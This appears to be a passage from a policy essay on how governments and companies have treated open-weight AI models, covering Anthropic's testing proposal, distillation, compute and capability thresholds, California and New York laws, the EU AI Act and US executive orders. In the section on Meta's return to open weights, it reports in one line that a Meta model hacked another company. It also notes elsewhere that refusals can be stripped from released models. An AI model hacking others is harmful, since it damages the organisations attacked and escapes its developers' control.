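The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend). Amodei thought testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate out of self-interest, at least on biological weapons.

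Amodei and the letter's signatories are closer on distillation than the publicity suggests. The signatories defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern that targeted laws and commercial rules should address. Amodei said he wanted the same thing.

Deciding which distillation is unlawful is hard. Axios reported that the administration was treating large-scale distillation as theft if it involved fake accounts, evasion of access controls or violations of an American company's terms. It is reasonable to punish the use of fake accounts, but punishing violations of terms of use is more troubling because closed companies write the terms. If the government enforced any terms they wrote, Anthropic could forbid rivals to learn from its models' answers, and the government would enforce the ban. This is a more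 convincing example of how regulatory capture could happen than anything in the testing proposal.

### Do the proposals suit Anthropic?

AI Central observed that Amodei's proposals suited Anthropic's commercial interests, since restrictions on chips and distillation would protect the large investment that a leading model requires. Just Security was harsher and called his approach an "indirect way of eliminating its major existing open source competitors". The criticism is somewhat persuasive because the strongest open models are mostly Chinese. A Chinese developer such as Moonshot might have little worth releasing if it lacked enough chips and had no access to American models' answers, even though no rule mentioned open weights.

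Something like this may now be happening. In mid-November the US government issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round chip controls by renting computers in other countries (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). Meanwhile, Anthropic had made its models harder to distil. Later that month, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described both the government and American labs as clamping down on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on.

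Amodei answered the charge of self-interest by saying that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal". He also pointed out that he had held the same views for years before Kimi K3 threatened Anthropic's sales. It counts in his favour that he rejected the ban, the measure that would most obviously have benefited his company. His testing requirement would also apply to Anthropic's models.

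Anthropic has also stuck to positions that hurt its business. Axios reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company in February after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. That makes it harder to believe that Anthropic's talk of safety is only a sales strategy, though it doesn't explain why the company favours these particular rules.

A company can also sincerely believe in safety tests and benefit from a law that requires them. In its prospectus for investors, Anthropic warned that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to "competitors that do not adopt similar constraints", as TechCentral.ie reported. A testing law would make those competitors adopt some of the constraints. Since Anthropic already does much of the testing, the law might burden it far less than a rival. A company in that position would have this reason to want the law whether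 it believed in the tests or only wanted to slow its rivals.

### The other side's interests

The industry letter's backers also had plenty to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that thousands of companies would need to run their own models. It also wants to sell more to China, which Huang had described as a potential $50 billion market, according to Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI*. Amodei's proposal on chips would directly reduce those sales. In November Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to the former head of a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

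Meta makes its money from advertising and publishes its own models, so it gains if nobody can charge much for a model. Mark Zuckerberg's warnings about "regulatory capture" also protected Meta's model releases. Microsoft sells computing time and hosts both open and closed models, so it profits from cheap models as long as customers run them on its servers. Palantir, another early signatory, had announced in July that it would work with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for US government agencies.

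Google and OpenAI's reasons for signing the letter are harder to explain, since both earn far more from closed models than from open ones and would gain from having fewer rivals. They may have agreed with the letter, and they may also have thought it unwise to be the last holdouts once most of their customers had signed. EleutherAI, a non-profit with no comparable business to protect, also signed.

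Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money. He may be right about the motives. A financial interest is a good reason to suspect that an advocate has left something out, but it doesn't make the advocate's claims false. Sellers of smoke alarms have a motive to say that alarms save lives, and that claim can still be tested by comparing fires in houses with and without them.

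Some claims in this dispute deserve more suspicion than others. Anyone can compare the prices of Kimi K3 and Claude, so Nvidia's interest in the comparison matters little. The founders' survey calls for more caution, because the people who ran it wanted a particular answer and outsiders can't see the data. Anthropic's account of how much others distill its models has the same weakness, since the evidence is in its own records. Independent testing would help with both kinds of dispute about safety if neither side chose the testers.

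### Can thresholds make the burden fair?

The obvious way to address unequal costs is to exempt small developers. Townhall complains that if Congress set up an approval process based on model size, Anthropic would clear the threshold and start-ups would not. But a process that applies only to large models would exempt small ones, so the complaint seems to make sense only for a start-up that wants to release a large model. The definition of "large" therefore matters a good deal, and lawmakers could base it on computing power, revenue or ability.

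Computing power is a useful basis for a threshold because developers know roughly how much they will use before they start training. A high threshold also tends to apply to well-funded developers. Judging by Kapoor and colleagues' estimate for Llama 2, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars at early-2024 prices, so a $1 million test would have added less than 1% to the cost. Developers who can pay for such a run can't plausibly claim that the test would ruin them.

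Distillation weakens this threshold. A small laboratory could download a strong open model, train it further on answers from a stronger one and publish the result, using a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations. If the law counted only the laboratory's own training, it would not cover a very capable model. But if it also counted the original developer's training, a student who made a small change to a huge model might face the same paperwork as Anthropic.

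Revenue is the best guide to which developers can pay for compliance, and a revenue threshold would exempt most volunteers and university groups. But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. An exempt non-profit could publish a model that helps people make a virus, while a bank would need approval for a harmless model that sorts its post. A well-funded start-up might also be exempt because it has no sales. A revenue threshold makes sense for routine duties such as annual reports, where the main worry is the cost of compliance, but not for tests of whether a model could help cause a pandemic.

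A threshold based on ability fits the danger best, and Amodei chose this kind. Its weakness is that somebody has to test every model to find out which ones need full testing. A short, cheap set of standard tests could clear most models, leaving the more expensive tests for the few that do well. Amodei's post doesn't specify what "sufficiently capable" means or who would decide, and open developers have good reason to want answers before they agree.

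He also gave models from start-ups and universities as examples of the less capable ones that would be exempt. Their models are usually less capable, but won't always be. Suppose the twelve-person non-profit finds a cheaper way to train models and produces one with as much knowledge of virology as the best closed model. Misuse of that model would do as much harm as if Google had made it, so exempting small organisations would be a mistake. But if the non-profit has to pay for the tests itself, the competition objection applies in full.

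The public could pay for testing instead. The British and American government institutes published their preliminary tests of Kimi K3 only a week after its release. A former State Department official estimated in Just Security that $60 million a year would give the American institute a robust capacity for such work. The industry letter's signatories themselves asked for public investment in shared evaluation tools. Free tests would remove most of the fixed cost. The government would also need a deadline for finishing them, because a small laboratory can't wait six months for a result while its model goes out of date.

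Paying for the tests doesn't help a developer whose model fails them. A closed company could add filters, monitor its customers and perhaps still sell the model, while the non-profit might have to keep its weights private. No threshold can remove this advantage for closed companies, because it comes from the control that an open developer gives up by releasing weights. If the model is dangerous enough, the public has good reason to accept that advantage. The non-profit could still offer its model through an API, but it would need the servers, security and abuse-monitoring staff that large closed companies already have.

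## What did later commitments and laws do with the objections?

In February 2024, before it had written any rule to restrict downloadable models, the US government asked for comments on what to do about them, as President Biden's executive order required. NTIA, which ran the consultation, received 332 comments and later said it had based its findings largely on these and on its meetings with experts. The objections therefore had their best chance of influencing policy in this consultation.

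### What Mozilla and Meta asked for

Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, organised a letter to Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary. Its nearly 50 signatories included computer scientists, science policy think tanks and campaigners against housing discrimination. According to Mozilla (2024), they argued that open models have large benefits, that the government should look at marginal risk, and that it should regulate uses of AI rather than models. They also did not want the national security agencies to develop the policy alone. An agency whose job is to prevent attacks will look for ways to misuse a model, but has little reason to count the research it makes possible.

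Meta, the biggest open developer, sent a much longer answer. The company asked the government not to "implement hard law at this time" and to build instead on voluntary efforts such as the White House commitments, which it had signed eight months earlier. It wanted Congress to legislate eventually, once there were common standards, so that the states wouldn't each write their own rules.

Meta also conceded that "not necessarily every model should be open sourced". It had published only a demonstration and a paper for Audiobox, which generates sound, because people might use the model to impersonate someone's voice. Asked whether a developer could regain control of published weights, Meta said it knew of no method that a determined and well-funded opponent couldn't defeat. It wanted NIST, the US standards agency, to develop common tests and thresholds, which would help Meta decide "how and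 whether" to release certain models.

The comment also shows that Meta interpreted the White House commitment on guarding weights as a measure against theft. Meta promised to restrict its staff's access to the weights of frontier models until it had finished assessing them for release.

### The government decides to monitor

NTIA reported in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence to determine whether restrictions on open weights were justified or ever would be. Its advice was to watch for risks but "refrain from restricting the availability of open model weights for currently available systems" (NTIA, *FACT SHEET*, 2024).

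Under NTIA's monitoring plan, officials would choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign and prepare possible responses. To monitor the risk of AI helping someone make a weapon, they would track what the models could explain and how easily people could get the materials. Once a sign crossed its threshold, they might control the materials, require a licence before release, or allow the public to use a model only through a hosted service. The agency thought limits on weights would heavily burden open developers and so should require significant evidence of risk.

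NTIA admitted that the evidence may arrive only after someone has released a dangerous model, so it proposed studying the best closed models to preview what open ones would soon do. It wanted the government to encourage audits of some closed models, and to require them where it had the authority. Under this plan, companies with closed models would have faced some of the first duties.

"Policymaking runway" is NTIA's term for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. By 2026 most estimates put this gap at four to eight months, which is very little time to run tests, agree on what the results mean and pass a law.

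NTIA used marginal risk as its main way of judging open models, as the letter's signatories had asked. But the signatories had taken the idea from academic research that NTIA could also read, so NTIA might have reached the same position without the letter. NTIA also kept licences and outright restrictions as options, which Mozilla is unlikely to have wanted.

President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, released that July, moved further towards the open developers' position by making it federal policy to encourage open-source and open-weight AI, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

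### A promise to withhold models

On 21 May 2024, while NTIA was still working on its report, sixteen companies made a much stronger promise. They agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies included Meta, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu (now Z.AI), all of which publish model weights.

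Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them. It also had to explain how it chose those thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. It committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds.

Open developers could sign because the text gave them a lot of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". As before, the promise to guard weights covers only "unreleased" ones, so it ends once the weights are published. No clause requires a company to recall a model or monitor everyone who uses it.

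The promise also covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. An open model six months behind the leaders might not be covered, even if it could do more damage than any model that existed when the companies signed.

For a model that does qualify, the Seoul text requires the company to assess how well its safeguards reduce the risks of "foreseeable use and misuse". The text doesn't mention testing a copy of the model without its refusals, but an open developer that took this clause seriously would have to do so, because the loss of those refusals is foreseeable. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss.

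### Meta's thresholds

The signatories of the Seoul commitments were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework that month and tied it to the commitments. Like them, the framework covers only forthcoming models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

The framework starts from catastrophes that Meta wants to prevent, involving cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and asks what a model would contribute to each. There are three levels of risk:

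- At the critical level, a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of these scenarios, and Meta can't reduce the risk enough. Meta stops developing it.
- At the high level, a model would give significant help without making the whole attack possible. Meta keeps it in-house and tries to reduce the risk.
- At the moderate level, a model would give no significant help. Meta may release it.

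The company best known for open models accepted in writing that it might have to withhold a model. This makes it harder to argue that open developers can't accept any limits on release.

The word "uniquely" makes Meta's critical threshold a test of marginal risk. If a rival has already published a model that could guide someone through the same attack, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it. Open developers had urged NTIA to use the same reasoning, and it has the same weakness here, because each release can make the next one look safer. Meta also assesses its own models against the threshold.

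### California and the shutdown duty

California came closest to writing an impossible duty into law. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A later version covered only those that also cost over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have had to be able to shut it down completely. They also couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

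An early draft of California's SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as covering all copies and derivatives of a model, which an open developer could not have carried out. In the summer of 2024, Senator Scott Wiener narrowed the duty to models the developer still controlled, and said he was responding to open developers' concerns. Of the changes that followed objections, this one is the most clearly connected to them. Under the new wording, Meta could have met the duty by being able to shut down the model on its own servers, and still published the weights.

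That August, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in *Fortune* that programmers would hesitate to build on open models if somebody could delete them. By then, the bill no longer required anyone to have that ability.

The dispute over who was responsible for modified versions lasted longer. Under the August amendments, a company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer had to consider the modified versions when it judged the risk of release. This reassured start-ups that build on other people's models, but it didn't help Meta, because removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million.

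It is fair for the rule to hold a developer responsible when someone removes a model's refusals, because any developer can expect that, but it is less reasonable when a $9 million project teaches the model something new.

The August amendments also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", which an open developer can meet on the day it releases a model. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI had sent Wiener a joint letter of concerns that month, but he credited Anthropic's suggestions for several of the changes, so open developers can't take credit for all of them.

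The bill would have affected very few developers, since even the whole Llama 2 series had cost a small fraction of $100 million to train.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. Neither reason is about open weights, and the first could justify a law that covers more open models. OpenAI and several members of Congress had also opposed the bill, so it is hard to say how much the open developers' objections influenced the veto.

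### The state laws that passed

Newsom then asked Li and two other experts to advise California on AI policy. Rishi Bommasani, one of the lead writers of their June 2025 report, had warned in a 2023 policy brief about duties that open developers couldn't meet. Wiener drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. People who shared the open developers' concerns therefore helped shape the law, which is better evidence of influence than the veto.

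New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, which originally prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law and removed the prohibition.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
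| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Similar to SB 53 |
| Condition on release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Similar to SB 53 |
| Shutdown duty | Yes, for copies the developer controls | None | None |
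| Deadline to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

An open developer can keep every promise in the last two columns. SB 53 counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deploying it, so the law allows developers to publish weights but applies its reporting duties when they do. It requires developers to describe their security practices for "unreleased" weights. The White House pledge used the same word, which made the pledge acceptable to Meta.

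To achieve this compatibility, the states gave up the power to stop a release. A company that publishes an honest framework and follows it has met its main duty under these laws, even if its thresholds are too high. The laws will help outsiders see when a company is taking a large risk, but won't necessarily stop the company from taking it.

### Europe's exemption and where it ends

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives open models a partial exemption. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documents for regulators and for the companies that build on their models. A developer is exempt from both requirements if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, publishes the weights, and describes the model's architecture and use. It still has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

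The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. All the requirements then apply whatever the licence, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The licence matters too. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Meta's newest large open model, Muse Spark Open, seems to fail this test. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model. Muse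 Glimmer, a smaller Meta model, has the standard Apache 2.0 licence and should pass.

Muse Spark Open may also be close to the systemic-risk threshold. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion at a time, and the usual rule of thumb counts only those in use:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 4.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4 × 10¹³ tokens

If Meta trained the model on more than about 40 trillion tokens, the model would exceed the threshold and lose the exemption, even with a fully compliant licence.

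In July 2023, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and their co-signatories asked for proportionate duties and separate treatment for open source, which the EU AI Act's open-source exemption roughly provides. They also asked for room to test systems in real-world conditions as part of research, but the Act's research exemption expressly excludes such testing. France and Germany had also pushed for lighter rules on general-purpose models, partly to protect companies such as Mistral, and they had far more power over the final text than a coalition of non-profits and code-hosting sites.

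Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its legal provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. That person is then responsible for the modification, while the first developer keeps its duties for the original model. A small start-up can therefore fine-tune an open model without taking on a provider's duties, but the rule doesn't settle who is liable if the modified model harms someone.

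### Meta refuses to sign the code

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, signatories must protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. This avoids a security duty that lasts as long as the model exists. The chapter also waives the security requirements for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain very little by stealing the weaker model.

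Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He didn't claim that developers of open models couldn't comply, and Mistral, which publishes many of its models, did sign. Meta's refusal is therefore poor evidence that the code is incompatible with open weights. Meta must still comply with the Act, under which the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

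### Thirty days for the US government

By 2026 American officials had become much more worried about AI and hacking. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government evaluate their models before deployment (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). President Trump planned to sign an executive order on the subject that month but postponed it. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

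The order Trump signed on 2 June set a 30-day government review period, down from a proposed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Taft attributes the postponement to concern about American competitiveness. This concern was a general industry complaint, so the shorter period was not obviously a concession to open developers.

Under the review set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners".

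The order is worded as if there were a stage between government review and public release, though press reports often describe it simply as a review before public release. The government reviews the model first, then selected partners such as power companies get early access, and then presumably everyone else does. A company with closed models can do this easily by opening accounts for the partners, but a developer that normally publishes its weights to everyone on the same day would have to add a private stage, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

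The test is also classified, so although officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", a volunteer collective is unlikely to learn how its model was judged. The process is voluntary, however, and the order says that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a mandatory licence for the "publication, release, or distribution" of a model. Officials therefore cannot use the order to create the licensing system that Howard and Mozilla feared in 2023, although Congress could still enact one.

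In late June, Meta was the only major US developer that hadn't agreed to the reviews, according to a New York Times report cited in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). The headline *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) suggests that the delay was expected to be short. It is unclear whether Meta has since signed.

Meta's leading model at the time, Muse Spark, was closed. The company had abandoned its usual practice in April by releasing that model without the weights, so an open developer's resistance to release conditions doesn't explain much of its hesitation.

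### Meta returns to open weights

On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, and Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he opposed restrictions on foreign open models and wanted Washington to remove obstacles for American ones. Only days earlier, one of Meta's models had hacked another company, according to the headline of *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

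As safeguards, Zuckerberg also proposed giving the government early access to the most powerful models, along with engineers to find and fix security problems, but without delaying releases (PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*). This is close to what the June order asks for. It remains unresolved what happens if the government finds a serious problem and can't fix it by the release date.

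The other safeguard is a board with the power to approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and review whether its models meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). PYMNTS stresses that this "independent board", not Zuckerberg, would decide on the criteria. But if this is Meta's board of directors, its independence is limited, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

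The timing of the board's review matters even more. A board that reviews a closed model a month after launch can still order changes, but it has to finish reviewing an open model before the weights are released. The phrase "review whether releases meet those standards" could mean a review before or after release.

Meta announced Muse Wonder, its most advanced system, on 12 October and kept it closed, then released Muse Spark Open three days later (Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026)). According to TechCentral.ie, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology. Zuckerberg had suggested in a podcast that it could be dangerous for Meta's competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

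Meta's practice now resembles the policy that many critics of open release wanted, which was to keep the strongest model private and publish one some way behind it. Safety commitments didn't necessarily cause this. A company that has spent heavily on a leading model has a commercial reason not to give it away, and Meta told NTIA in 2024 that publishing an expensive model might not make business sense.

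Between the essay and the October releases, Meta and five other technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The 29 September accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. These duties concern how a company supervises itself, and an open developer with a board and money for an auditor could accept them. A volunteer collective has neither, but the government asked only very large companies to sign.

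### China has not settled its position

The strongest open models of 2026 are mostly Chinese, so the Chinese government's decisions may matter more to open release than those made in California or the EU. In July, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called on the world to "encourage open source and openness", and some observers took this as a permanent endorsement of open weights.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees, concluding that the Chinese government wants both development and security and hasn't decided what to do when they conflict. The second of Xi's four views on AI in that speech was about ensuring security and control, and he also called for better measures against loss of control. A Chinese regulation on generative AI likewise commits the state to giving equal emphasis to development and security.

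So far, Chinese officials seem to have given the benefits of openness more weight than the risks. Chinese models have spread into businesses around the world, start-ups have attracted investors, and cheap open models put pressure on American companies' prices. Since the government could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights, Webster infers that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

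Webster doubts the common prediction that China will crack down on open models when they help dissidents, because the authorities already check the identity of internet users and watch the platforms where dissidents would need to reach people. The best models also require expensive hardware and have some political limits trained into them. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible reason for a crackdown, though no such threat had led to one when he wrote in August.

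China has since moved a little towards control by proposing export controls in October. People abroad can download any weights published online, so a strict version of these controls would in effect require developers to get permission before publishing any covered model. Moonshot would then face a tougher condition on its next Kimi model than Meta faces under any of the American measures, and it might not get permission even if the model passed a safety test.
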